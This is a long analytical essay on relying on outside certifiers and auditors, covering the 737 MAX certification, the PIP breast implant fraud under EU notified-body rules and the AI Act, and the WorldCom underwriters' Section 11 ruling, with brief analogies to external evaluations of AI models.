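A change meets the criteria if, for example, it uses new technology or existing technology in a novel way, needs an exemption or a special safety condition, or affects an item on the validating authority's list of safety priorities. The manufacturer proposes a classification and the certificating authority confirms it. A validating authority that disagrees can raise the matter later, but in the meantime it must follow the route the certificating authority chose.

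Even in a technical validation, the validating authority must rely on its counterpart "to the maximum extent possible". It must justify any request to read a test report that supports a finding of compliance, and its own managers must approve the request. According to EASA, the usual justifications are a new issue that calls for judgement and a sensitive matter connected with an accident to a similar product.

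EASA approved the MAX under the fifth revision, and its team concentrated on the new features that others had pointed out. The sixth revision, which took effect in March 2018 according to EASA's *FAQ n.44038*, extended this reliance. Aviation Today's *EASA, FAA Reduce Certification Duplication* (2017) had reported that it would permit "increased acceptance of approvals without technical involvement". The two authorities were therefore reducing their checks on each other in the months before the first MAX crash.

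### Boeing engineers acting for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, and the agency had authorised certain Boeing engineers, who remained Boeing employees, to approve data and find compliance on its behalf. A European airline that bought a MAX therefore relied on EASA, which relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing's authorised engineers, who worked from the analyses of Boeing's designers. Both the FAA's and EASA's approvals could rest on Boeing's account of its own design.

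After the crashes, the FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel included members from nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU, and none of its FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work, and the panel held in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that even extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the authority stays engaged and supervises it well.

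The FAA had not met that condition. The office that supervised Boeing also had to certify whatever the FAA had not delegated, and it probably had too few specialists for both jobs. Some of the office's engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the MAX. The panel also heard of signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the engineers acting for the FAA. It recommended that the FAA make sure those engineers could talk to FAA staff without fear of punishment.

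### What MCAS did, and who knew about it

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to meet the rules on how an aircraft must handle as it approaches a stall, when the wings lose lift. A sensor measured the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

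The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. EASA (2020) adds that many pilots didn't know MCAS existed, and that no caution light indicated that the sensor was faulty. EASA's later flight tests showed that the MAX is stable without MCAS. Boeing needed MCAS to comply fully with the handling rules, but the way it built MCAS made the aircraft dangerous.

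Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later extended it to low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes this as a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one, but some certification documents still described the earlier design. The panel found that the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to independently judge how Boeing proposed to certify it. The draft flight crew manual originally described MCAS. After that description was removed, the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of the function either.

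Boeing had also underestimated the danger. It classed an unintended movement by MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Indonesian investigators later found that this classification allowed a less rigorous analysis.

According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to the agency as novel or critical. EASA had instead looked closely at the new engines, the electrically controlled wing spoilers and the cockpit displays. EASA had an interest in saying that it hadn't been properly told, but the panel's findings support its account, since the FAA could hardly explain a function it didn't understand. The word "adequately" leaves open whether MCAS appeared somewhere in the papers EASA received.

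Other American inquiries put more weight on concealment. The House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, customers and pilots, and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. Only one of the two stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

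### The warning after the first crash

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. The aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, when the crew switched off the electric trim (the motor that moves the stabiliser) and landed safely. On 7 November the FAA warned that one faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and make the aircraft hard to control. It ordered airlines to add instructions for handling this to the flight manual. EASA endorsed the order and published it the same day, and airlines continued to fly the MAX.

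On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees and the right one 15.3. According to the preliminary accident report, the crew carried out the checklist for a runaway stabiliser and switched off the electric trim, but found that the manual trim wheel wasn't working. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off.

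After the November warning, authorities had most of the information they needed to doubt the certification. They knew that a single sensor failure could repeatedly force the nose down, and that this had probably led to a crash. The FAA and EASA assumed that trained pilots could manage the fault, as Boeing had in its design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later recommended that the FAA reconsider how it analyses risk and chooses interim measures after a fatal accident.

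### Who grounded the aircraft first

China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX on 11 March, the day after the second crash. The same day, the FAA told foreign authorities it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS, but it didn't ground the aircraft. EASA banned the MAX on 12 March for European airlines and for foreign airlines flying to, from or within the EU. It cited technical evidence that the two accidents had similar causes. Canada followed on 13 March, and the FAA issued its own ban at about the same time or later that day.

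China and the EU therefore acted before the FAA, which normally leads on Boeing's aircraft. Neither waited for an accident investigation to finish, and the Ethiopian investigators didn't publish even a preliminary report until April. That autumn, AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the panel's findings a blow to the FAA's "long-established primacy" among regulators.

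### Re-examining the doubtful parts

Within days of the ban, EASA set four conditions for the aircraft's return, according to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*. One was a sufficient understanding of both accidents. On 1 April EASA told the FAA what it planned to examine.

EASA independently reviewed all the certification work on Boeing's repairs. It also searched the flight controls, and linked systems such as the autopilot, the cockpit alerts and the airspeed instruments, for weaknesses like those in MCAS. It did not reopen the approval of the whole aircraft. About 20 experts worked on the review for about 20 months, auditing Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer and running their own simulator sessions and flight tests. EASA reports several problems unrelated to the MCAS software:

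- **Wiring.** A failure in one bundle of wires could have moved the stabiliser without a command. Boeing had to separate the wires. EASA then checked the spoilers' wiring as well and found it acceptable.
- **Workload.** In the simulator, the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed readings demanded too much of pilots, so EASA required a new one.
- **Reaction time.** Boeing had set the minimum height for using the autopilot on the assumption that pilots would recognise a fault within half a second. EASA found the evidence for this too weak and used one second.
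- **Hazard analyses.** EASA reviewed those for six systems. It found no unsafe condition but questioned whether Boeing had followed accepted practice.

EASA concluded that the flawed methods behind MCAS were "not an isolated case". It had found a systemic weakness in how Boeing assessed safety, but also that this weakness had produced relatively few dangerous results. Boeing agreed to improve its methods for the next version, the 737-10, and for all later 737s.

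Even in this review, EASA relied on others to some extent. Its director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had run its own tests and "did not rely on others", but its assessment of one failure case drew partly on other authorities' tests because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to Boeing's simulator. EASA disclosed this and planned to complete the work after the aircraft returned to service.

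The FAA published its final approval of the modified MAX on 20 November 2020. EASA lifted its ban on 27 January 2021, and the Brazilian and Canadian authorities had also acted by then, as Engineering News' *Boeing 737 MAX cleared to return to service by European aviation regulators* notes. The FAA and EASA required the same changes to the aircraft itself, including new software to stop a single sensor failure from causing a runaway like those in the accidents.

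EASA's operating rules differed from the FAA's in two main ways. EASA explicitly allowed crews to silence a falsely triggered stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, because the constant vibration distracts them. It also temporarily prohibited using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings, because its simulator tests had not fully shown that the aircraft could make them safely after a sensor failure. These differences are modest given 20 months of separate work. The wiring change is better evidence of the review's value, although both agencies ended up requiring it.

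### New American law and wider acceptance for small aircraft

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA about any system, such as MCAS, that can move the flight controls or change the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA still delegates certification work to manufacturers' employees, but it must approve each person who acts on its behalf, and the law penalises supervisors who interfere with their work.

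Which?'s *When will the Boeing 737 Max fly in the UK* (2021) reported that the FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. The agency let Boeing issue some of these certificates again in September 2025.

As part of the 737 MAX's return to service, the European regulator EASA required Boeing to study the cockpit alerts within a year and to develop a more reliable source of angle-of-attack data, first for the 737-10 and then for aircraft already in service. Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* reports that other regulators hinted at further demands, but only EASA said what it expected and by when.

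The system of mutual acceptance between EASA and the FAA survived the crashes. A seventh revision of the procedures took effect in November 2023, and the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* lists an amendment from June 2025. For low-risk small aircraft, the two authorities now rely on each other more than they did before. *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft* (Daeschler, 2024) set out an arrangement for conventional gliders, balloons, light aeroplanes and small helicopters, and EASA and the FAA reissued its terms in February 2026. Under this arrangement, whose stated goal is automatic acceptance, the validating authority normally reads only the flight manual, the maintenance instructions and the noise and emissions data. It still takes part in decisions on new safety conditions and new ways of showing compliance.

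That arrangement doesn't cover large airliners, and the formal rules give little indication of how much EASA now checks those in practice. Sofema Aviation Services (2026), a training company, argues that practice still varies with events such as the MAX grounding, even though the legal framework is highly harmonised. Mutual acceptance has therefore recovered fully for aircraft on which a mistake would endanger few people, but its recovery is less certain for large airliners, where a mistake could kill hundreds.

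### Was the presumption wrong, or only badly informed?

One reading of the case is that EASA should never have presumed that the FAA's findings were sound. The procedures partly support this reading, because they require the validating authority to justify each review of the evidence and let the certifying authority decide which changes warrant review. The presumption that the FAA had made its own assessment was also false for MCAS.

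But checking everything again would take a great deal of work. If EASA's 20 experts worked full time, the review took about 33 person-years, and it covered only part of one aircraft, whose faults two crashes had already revealed. The system also had a good record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. That rate also depends on pilots, maintenance and much else, so it doesn't prove that mutual acceptance is safe, but it makes it unlikely that authorities routinely approve dangerous designs.

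More checking by EASA also would probably not have been enough. During the original approval, EASA gave special attention to the wiring rules and the handling of unreliable airspeed data, yet its later review found faults in both areas. The FAA and EASA also let Boeing use older standards to certify parts carried over from earlier 737s. The panel found that the FAA followed this rule correctly, but that the rule didn't deal adequately with the combined effect of many changes. A second authority that applies the same rule is likely to miss the same problem.

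The other interpretation, that the presumption was sound but relied on incomplete disclosure, explains more of what happened before the first crash. If EASA had known that MCAS could repeatedly move the stabiliser based on a single sensor's readings, it would have had good grounds to examine the system. But disclosure might not have led to a review. Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration, and under the sixth revision a known technology isn't automatically novel when it first appears on another product line. Boeing's "major" rating would have made MCAS seem even less important.

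Incomplete disclosure also can't explain why EASA kept relying on the FAA in the four months between the crashes. EASA knew about the hazard by then and accepted the FAA's judgement that a pilot procedure would control it. The presumption that EASA could rely on the FAA was reasonable in 2017, but the Lion Air crash should have suspended it for the flight controls, as the second crash did.

The new American disclosure duty addresses the earlier failure if manufacturers report honestly and the FAA passes the information on. EASA could rely less on both by asking for a list of every function that can move a flight control without a pilot's command, and by choosing some hazard analyses to read without having to justify its choice. That list would have included MCAS, whatever Boeing called it, but a reviewer would still have had to question the assumption that pilots would react in time.

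## Certification bodies, the PIP breast implants and the EU AI Act

When EASA accepted the FAA's work on the 737 MAX, it relied on another public authority. For many other products sold in the European Union, the manufacturer chooses and pays a private company to do the outside check. EU law calls these companies *notified bodies* because national governments approve them and then notify the European Commission. Notified bodies certify lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices, and under the AI Act they will certify some AI systems. In 2010 French regulators found that a breast implant maker had been using unapproved silicone for years while holding a notified body's certificate.

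### What a certificate does

Each member state has an authority that approves and supervises certifiers. A manufacturer may use any approved certifier in the EU. If the certifier is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product to declare that the product meets EU requirements. Other member states must then normally allow the product onto their markets without repeating the check. For many low-risk products, the law doesn't require a certifier, and the manufacturer applies the CE mark on its own responsibility.

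In September 2003 the EU moved breast implants into class III, the highest risk class for medical devices. Under the procedure that the Court of Justice later considered, the certifier examined the design dossier and audited the manufacturer's quality system, meaning the procedures meant to make every unit match the design. The certifier also returned periodically to check whether the manufacturer followed those procedures.

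The law required the certifier to presume that a quality system was adequate if it implemented the relevant *harmonised standards*, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Patients therefore relied on a certifier that was relying on a presumption. None of its compulsory tasks involved opening an implant and testing the gel.

### Industrial silicone behind a valid certificate

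Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, began filling implants with cheap industrial silicone in 2001. Its certifier was the German company TÜV Rheinland. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), between 1998 and 2008 TÜV made eight visits to PIP, all announced in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that he had ordered staff to hide the unapproved gel from TÜV's inspectors, and a French court sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud.

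More than 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, according to *EU postmarket surveillance plans for medical devices*. The first public signs of trouble came from their doctors, and *Poly Implant Prothèse silicone breast implants* dates the first reports of unusually frequent ruptures to 2007. The rise in ruptures led to more frequent factory inspections, which revealed that the gel was not medical grade, according to *Comparison of the Explantation Rate of Poly Implant Prothèse, Allergan, and Pérouse*. The French regulator issued its alert on 29 March 2010, about nine years after the fraud began.

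A British expert group found in 2012 that certain silicone compounds in the gel, though present at high levels, did not poison cells or damage DNA. That finding is relevant to how much harm the implants did, but not to whether the certificate was reliable, because PIP was selling a different product from the one TÜV had certified. In the terms used for AI models, the implants were outside the evaluation boundary, and PIP was hiding this.

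Checking PIP's purchase records might have exposed the switch. Suppose a factory makes 50,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, so it needs 15 tonnes of gel. If it has invoices for only 5 tonnes from the approved supplier, the other 10 tonnes must have come from elsewhere. A certifier can guard against forged invoices by asking the supplier to confirm them.

### A duty to be alert

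Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany on 1 December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that a certifier's work was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough as long as nothing suggested improper production. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the European Court of Justice what EU law required of TÜV.

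In February 2017, the Court of Justice held in Schmitt (C-219/15) that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. The directive then in force said only that they "may" make unannounced visits and, where necessary, carry out tests during them. But certifiers also had to withdraw or restrict a certificate if the manufacturer no longer met the requirements, and the Court reasoned that this obligation would be meaningless if they could ignore evidence of a problem. They therefore had a "duty to be alert". Once they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate could remain in force.

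The threshold is low, because the evidence has to show only that a device *may* fail to comply. Once the evidence meets that threshold, the optional powers can become compulsory. If a certifier learns of a sudden rise in ruptures, and only a surprise inspection or a laboratory test would show whether the device complies, another announced visit is not enough.

Below the threshold, a certifier can keep presuming that the manufacturer is honest. Patients' protection therefore depends on the certifier noticing warning signs, and the judgment leaves unclear how hard it has to look for them. On a narrow reading, the duty begins only when evidence reaches the certifier, so a certifier that never examines the manufacturer's invoices has no duty to act on what they show. The Court also required certifiers to act "with all due diligence", which supports a broader reading that includes evidence a careful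 auditor would have found.

The difference between the readings matters in Schmitt's case. Doctors had begun reporting ruptures the year before her operation, but a certifier that had not received those reports could say it had no warning. The narrow reading fits the wording of the directive and spares honest manufacturers the cost of repeated searches. But it also gives certifiers a reason not to investigate, particularly when the manufacturer is their customer.

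### Different results in Germany and France

The Court of Justice corrected the German appeal court on one point, holding that certification exists to protect the people who use the devices. It left the question of when a negligent certifier must compensate them to national law.

In June 2017 the Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim because the lower courts had found no warning signs that would have obliged TÜV to do more. In February 2020 the same court ruled on a health insurer's claim for the cost of removing PIP implants. It held that German law can make a certifier liable to patients for breaching its duties, and sent the case back to the appeal court to examine whether TÜV had breached them.

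French courts eventually reached a different result. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent.

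Courts in two countries thus reached different conclusions about the same certifier's work at the same factory. One reason is that the duty to be alert gives national courts wide discretion to decide what a careful certifier would have noticed. Liability was also a slow remedy for patients, since the Paris ruling came more than 11 years after the French alert. The prospect of damages may make certifiers more careful, but it doesn't help someone choosing an implant judge a certificate.

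### Surprise visits and stricter approval of certifiers

The judgment created some confusion, because the Commission had been recommending unannounced audits since 2013. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported doubts about whether certifiers still had to carry them out. The EU settled the question for medical devices seven weeks later by adopting a new Medical Device Regulation, which became mandatory on 26 May 2021, according to *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*.

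Under the regulation, certifiers must make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of its products. A manufacturer could still commit fraud for years before the first surprise visit. But it would have to hide the evidence all the time, because a visit could come on any working day, whereas PIP had to hide its industrial gel only on dates it knew in advance.

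The EU also changed how governments approve certifiers. A government might be lenient with a local company when most of the patients at risk live elsewhere. Since 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states have therefore joined the national authority to examine each certifier in *joint assessments*. Roughly 80 certifiers were approved for medical devices in the early 2010s, and about 50 held approval under the new regulation by 2025. Some certifiers merged or gave up the work, and British ones lost their status when the United Kingdom left the EU, so failed assessments don't account for the whole decline.

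### Presumptions in the AI Act

The AI Act applies much of this system to *high-risk* AI systems. These include AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, and AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and biometric identification. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the rules as the EU amended them in July 2026.

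Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a system that conforms to harmonised standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. If suitable standards don't exist, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same effect. Under Article 32, a company that certifies AI systems is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for certifiers if it demonstrates conformity with the relevant standards. Article 42 adds narrower presumptions. For example, if a provider trained and tested a system on data that reflect the setting where people will use it, the system is presumed to meet a related requirement on data quality.

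The presumptions based on standards apply only to what the standards cover. If a standard for emotion recognition sets accuracy limits for adults but doesn't mention children, a provider that follows it gains no presumption that its system is accurate for children. The person relying on the certificate needs to know about such gaps, but the CE mark doesn't show which standards the provider used or what they left out.

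Article 31 of the AI Act requires certifiers to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Certifiers may not do consultancy work that could conflict with their independence, and they need enough expert staff of their own to judge work they subcontract. These rules are stricter than the terms on which AI developers now choose their embedded evaluators. Faculty's parent company has a business tie to Anthropic, and a certifier with a similar tie to a provider would have trouble showing that it was independent.

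The AI Act's procedure for approving certifiers is lighter than the one for medical devices. The national authority checks the certifier, and the Commission and other member states then have two weeks to object if the certifier holds an accreditation certificate, or two months if it doesn't. The Act itself requires no joint assessment, but a company that certifies both medical devices and AI can go through a single combined assessment under the medical device rules.

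An approved certifier examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, then keeps the quality system under surveillance, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. During later audits it may run further tests on the AI system, but the Act doesn't require it to do so or to arrive unannounced. These rules are worded much like those the Court of Justice interpreted in Schmitt. The Act also requires certifiers to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if a system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it in time. A court could therefore find the same duty to be alert in the AI Act, but it would be similarly uncertain how hard a certifier must look.

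### Challenging a certifier and sorting its certificates

Under Article 36, a national authority must investigate without delay if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that a certifier no longer meets the requirements or is neglecting its duties. The certifier can respond to the objections. If the authority finds them justified, it restricts, suspends or withdraws the certifier's status, depending on how serious the failure is.

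Article 37 gives the Commission a separate power to investigate when there are reasons to doubt a certifier's competence. If the Commission finds that the certifier doesn't qualify, it asks the member state to act. If the member state doesn't, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the certifier's status itself. In both procedures, doubt is enough to start an inquiry, but the certifier keeps its status until an authority reaches a conclusion.

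Suppose an authority withdraws a certifier's status on 1 March 2029 because the certifier's staff approved biometric systems without reading the test results. The certifier must tell the affected providers by 11 March. The authority has about three months to report on how the failure affects existing certificates, and it must order the certifier to suspend or withdraw any that the certifier should not have issued.

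A provider with a sound certificate can keep it for nine months, until 1 December, if the authority in the provider's own country confirms that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another certifier takes immediate responsibility for the system in writing. The new certifier then has until 1 March 2030 to finish its own assessment. The authority can extend the old certificate three months at a time, up to 12 months in total.

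If the authority only suspends or restricts the certifier's status, its properly issued certificates can remain valid without a new certifier. This applies, for example, if the authority confirms within a month that the certificates pose no risk and sets a timetable for fixing the problem.

This response is more selective than the FDA's rejection of every study from two Chinese laboratories. It protects providers who did nothing wrong and avoids switching off useful systems all at once. But it works only if the authority can tell good certificates from bad ones. The authority probably can if the certifier lacked expertise in one kind of system. If the certifier invented its audit records, the authority may have to treat all its certificates as suspect.

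Irregular's clients had no comparable public rules when they learned of its faulty test environment. The AI Act gives certifiers a deadline for warning providers, and requires them to tell other certifiers when they refuse, suspend or withdraw an approval. A provider that fails with one certifier therefore can't assume the next one won't know. But these provisions don't require anyone to warn the deployer, so here too the deployer needs a contract that requires such warnings.

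Certificates last up to four years for biometric systems and up to five for AI in regulated products, whereas Brundage and colleagues think some audit conclusions remain valid for only days or weeks. The Act addresses the risk of outdated certificates mainly by requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count, even if they result from the system learning after its release. A certifier therefore has to judge in advance how far the system could change without becoming unsafe.

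### Most high-risk systems need no outside certifier

The Act lists eight sensitive areas of use. In seven of them the provider assesses its own system, and only the eighth, biometrics, can require an outside certifier. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the self-assessment procedure, in which the provider must check its quality management system and examine its technical documentation against the Act's requirements.

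| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric, with standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a certifier, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric, with no standards or specifications available, or not fully applied | A certifier | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven areas, including hiring and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
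| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisory authority acts as the certifier. For AI in regulated products, the July amendments clarify that adding a high-risk AI system doesn't by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a certifier. If the product's own law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still self-assess, provided it also follows standards or specifications covering the AI Act's requirements. General-purpose models don't need a certifier, and the Code of Practice for them creates no presumption of conformity.

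Even fewer systems will need a certifier as harmonised standards appear, because providers of biometric systems can follow the standards and assess their own systems. But the standards are late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives this as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. National authorities were also behind schedule.

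The postponement also lets more systems avoid assessment. A provider that puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A deployer can tell from the CE mark whether a certifier was responsible for the assessment, because the certifier's identification number must then follow the mark. A bank that buys a hiring tool will normally see no number, so it is relying on the provider's assessment of its own product. The bank should ask for the test results behind that assessment, as it would for a product without a CE mark.

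The Commission can extend compulsory certification to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough capable certifiers. PIP had a certificate from TÜV, but TÜV's eight visits included no independent check of what was in the implants. That is a reason for the Commission to also consider whether certifiers would test the AI systems and check the providers' records.

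## Relying on an auditor: the WorldCom underwriters and American AI audit laws

The Schmitt case was about the duties of a certifier whose customer had deceived it. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 covers parties that rely on an outside professional's work. Investment banks that sell a company's new shares or bonds rely on its auditor to check its accounts, and Section 11 determines when that reliance protects them from investors' lawsuits. In 2025 California considered giving AI developers similar protection if an outside body had certified their models, but the law it passed in September 2026 protects them much less.

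### Two levels of duty in one document

A company that offers securities to the American public files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for investors. If the statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it took effect, buyers can sue the company, its directors, the accountants who certified its figures, and the *underwriters*, the banks that bring the securities to market. The company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful, but the others can. Under the statute, published as govinfo's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, what they must prove depends on who stood behind the false statement:

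- **Parts with no expert behind them.** The bank must have investigated reasonably, and must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the statements were true.
- **Parts made on another expert's authority**, such as audited accounts. The bank must have had no reasonable ground to believe that the statements were untrue. It doesn't have to investigate.
- **The expert's own part.** The expert must have investigated reasonably.

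In each case the defendant must also have honestly held the belief. The standard of reasonableness is that of a prudent person managing their own property.

A bank can therefore presume that audited accounts are sound, but if they turn out to be false, it must prove that it had no reason to doubt them. This presumption has some justification because accountants must consent to being named and are liable for the figures they certify.

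The protection covers only claims that the expert made. A bank loses the protection if it had reason to believe that the registration statement misrepresented the expert's findings. The presumption of soundness for AI evaluations is similarly limited to an evaluation's stated claim.

### What WorldCom's banks relied on

WorldCom, then one of the world's largest telecommunications companies, sold $5 billion of bonds in May 2000 and $11.9 billion in May 2001. Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, was a lead underwriter for both sales. Arthur Andersen audited WorldCom.

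WorldCom's largest expense was *line costs*, mainly what it paid other companies to carry its customers' calls and data. In April 2001 its staff began recording some of these costs as capital spending, starting with an entry of $771 million, which made the company's expenses look smaller. WorldCom admitted the problem in June 2002 and went bankrupt in July. It later restated its accounts, with adjustments of about $76 billion.

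Investors sued the banks, and in December 2004 Judge Denise Cote decided whether the banks could win without a trial. The investors argued that the banks had done almost no investigation and had ignored warning signs (Cote, 2004, *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*). The banks answered that WorldCom's managers had hidden the fraud from nearly everyone, including Andersen.

For annual figures, the banks relied on accounts that Andersen had audited. For the first quarter of 2001, they relied on unaudited figures and a *comfort letter*, Andersen's report on a more limited review. Both sides agreed that the first-quarter figures were fraudulent but disagreed about whether the earlier accounts were false.

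### A cost ratio below the competitors'

WorldCom published its E/R ratio, which was its line costs as a share of its revenue. A lower ratio meant better performance. WorldCom's ratio for 1999 was significantly lower than those of its two closest competitors, Sprint and AT&T, according to *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a client note on the ruling by the law firm Proskauer.

Cote rejected the banks' argument that an audited figure could never be a red flag. She defined a red flag as any information that "strips a defendant of his confidence" in the audited figures. The banks had a duty to investigate the figures if a prudent person who had read WorldCom's annual report and knew about its competitors would have questioned them.

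This rule prevents circular reasoning. If an audited figure could never cast doubt on an audit, the banks could have dismissed the ratio because Andersen had approved it, even though they were using the ratio to judge whether Andersen's approval was reliable. The comparison with Sprint and AT&T avoids this problem because their figures didn't depend on Andersen's audit of WorldCom.

An internal WorldCom budget from March 2001 forecast line costs of $19.2 billion on revenue of $40.3 billion for the year, or 47.6% of revenue. WorldCom had reported 39.6% for 2000. At the forecast revenue, the difference of eight percentage points comes to about $3.2 billion. The budget also put first-quarter line costs at $4.65 billion, but WorldCom publicly reported $4.1 billion. The investors argued that anyone who reviewed the budget would have noticed the discrepancy.

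A low ratio could also have had an innocent explanation. WorldCom had bought companies with large networks of their own, which might have reduced what it paid to use other companies' networks. The ratio was therefore a reason to ask WorldCom how it kept its costs so low and to check the answer against its internal records, but it wasn't proof of fraud.

An AI developer can make the same kind of comparison. Suppose an external evaluator reports that a new model solves 15% of a set of hacking tasks, while two models with similar coding ability solve about 45% of the same tasks. The new model may be weaker at hacking, or the evaluator may have stopped the attempts too early or used a poor harness. The developer should at least ask for the token budget and read some of the failed attempts before treating the score as a reason to leave out a safeguard.

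### Why a comfort letter earned less protection

The banks didn't claim that Andersen's comfort letter turned the first-quarter figures into an expert's statement, so they had to show that they had investigated reasonably. They argued that obtaining the letter was enough. Cote held that the letter would be important evidence but was "insufficient by itself" to establish the defence.

The distinction follows from what the auditor had agreed to do. In an audit, the auditor examines the evidence behind the figures, certifies the result, and is liable for it under Section 11. For a comfort letter, the auditor does less work and certifies nothing. If the letter protected a bank as an audit does, neither the auditor nor the bank would have a duty under Section 11 to investigate the figures fully.

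The banks also said that they had too little time. Under *shelf registration*, an established company registers securities in advance and sells them later, when market conditions suit it. The law firm Weil noted that such a sale can happen within days or even hours, which limits how much an underwriter can investigate. Cote didn't accept that this had fundamentally changed the banks' duties. Evaluators who get only days with a model before release face a similar problem, and having a good reason for a limited check doesn't make its result more reliable.

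The banks' conduct also counted against them. Before the 2001 sale, they had lowered their internal credit ratings for WorldCom and tried to limit how much they lent it. This suggests they doubted the company when their own money was at risk.

The banks warned that a strict rule would force underwriters to hire a second accounting firm to repeat every auditor's work, which would make it more expensive for companies to raise money. Cote replied that underwriters had many options between a comfort letter and a new audit. For example, a bank that found unusual accounting methods could ask an independent accountant whether those methods were appropriate.

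When an AI developer hires outsiders to review its methods, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, the review is closer to a comfort letter than to an audit, because the reviewers haven't established the result themselves. A deployer should give such a review less weight than a finding from experts who ran their own tests.

### A question for a jury that no jury answered

Cote found enough evidence for a jury to decide that the ratio was a red flag or that the banks had been careless, so the banks couldn't avoid a trial on those issues. She made neither finding herself. She granted part of the banks' motion, though a later opinion in the case, available on Casemine, describes it as "largely denied".

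Citigroup had agreed to pay $2.575 billion before the ruling, and the other banks settled after it. Litigation 2005's *Breaking The Banks* (2005) reports that 14 banks had agreed to pay nearly $3 billion by the day before jury selection was due to begin in March 2005. By April only Andersen was still on trial. Settlements in the case eventually reached $6.1 billion.

These payments don't show that a jury would have found the banks liable. The investors claimed about $17 billion, and under Section 11 one defendant may have to pay for another's share of the damage, so a bank with a good defence could still have preferred to settle. The ruling is authority for the view that an audited figure can be a red flag, but it leaves open how unusual the figure has to be.

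### Do red flags look obvious only in hindsight?

People who search a collapsed company's accounts find odd figures, but sound companies have them too. Suppose a bank compares 20 of a company's financial ratios with those of its competitors, and each ratio has a 5% chance of looking abnormal for innocent reasons. If the ratios are independent, the chance that at least one looks abnormal is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If every such figure could make a bank liable, banks would have to distrust most of the audits they use.

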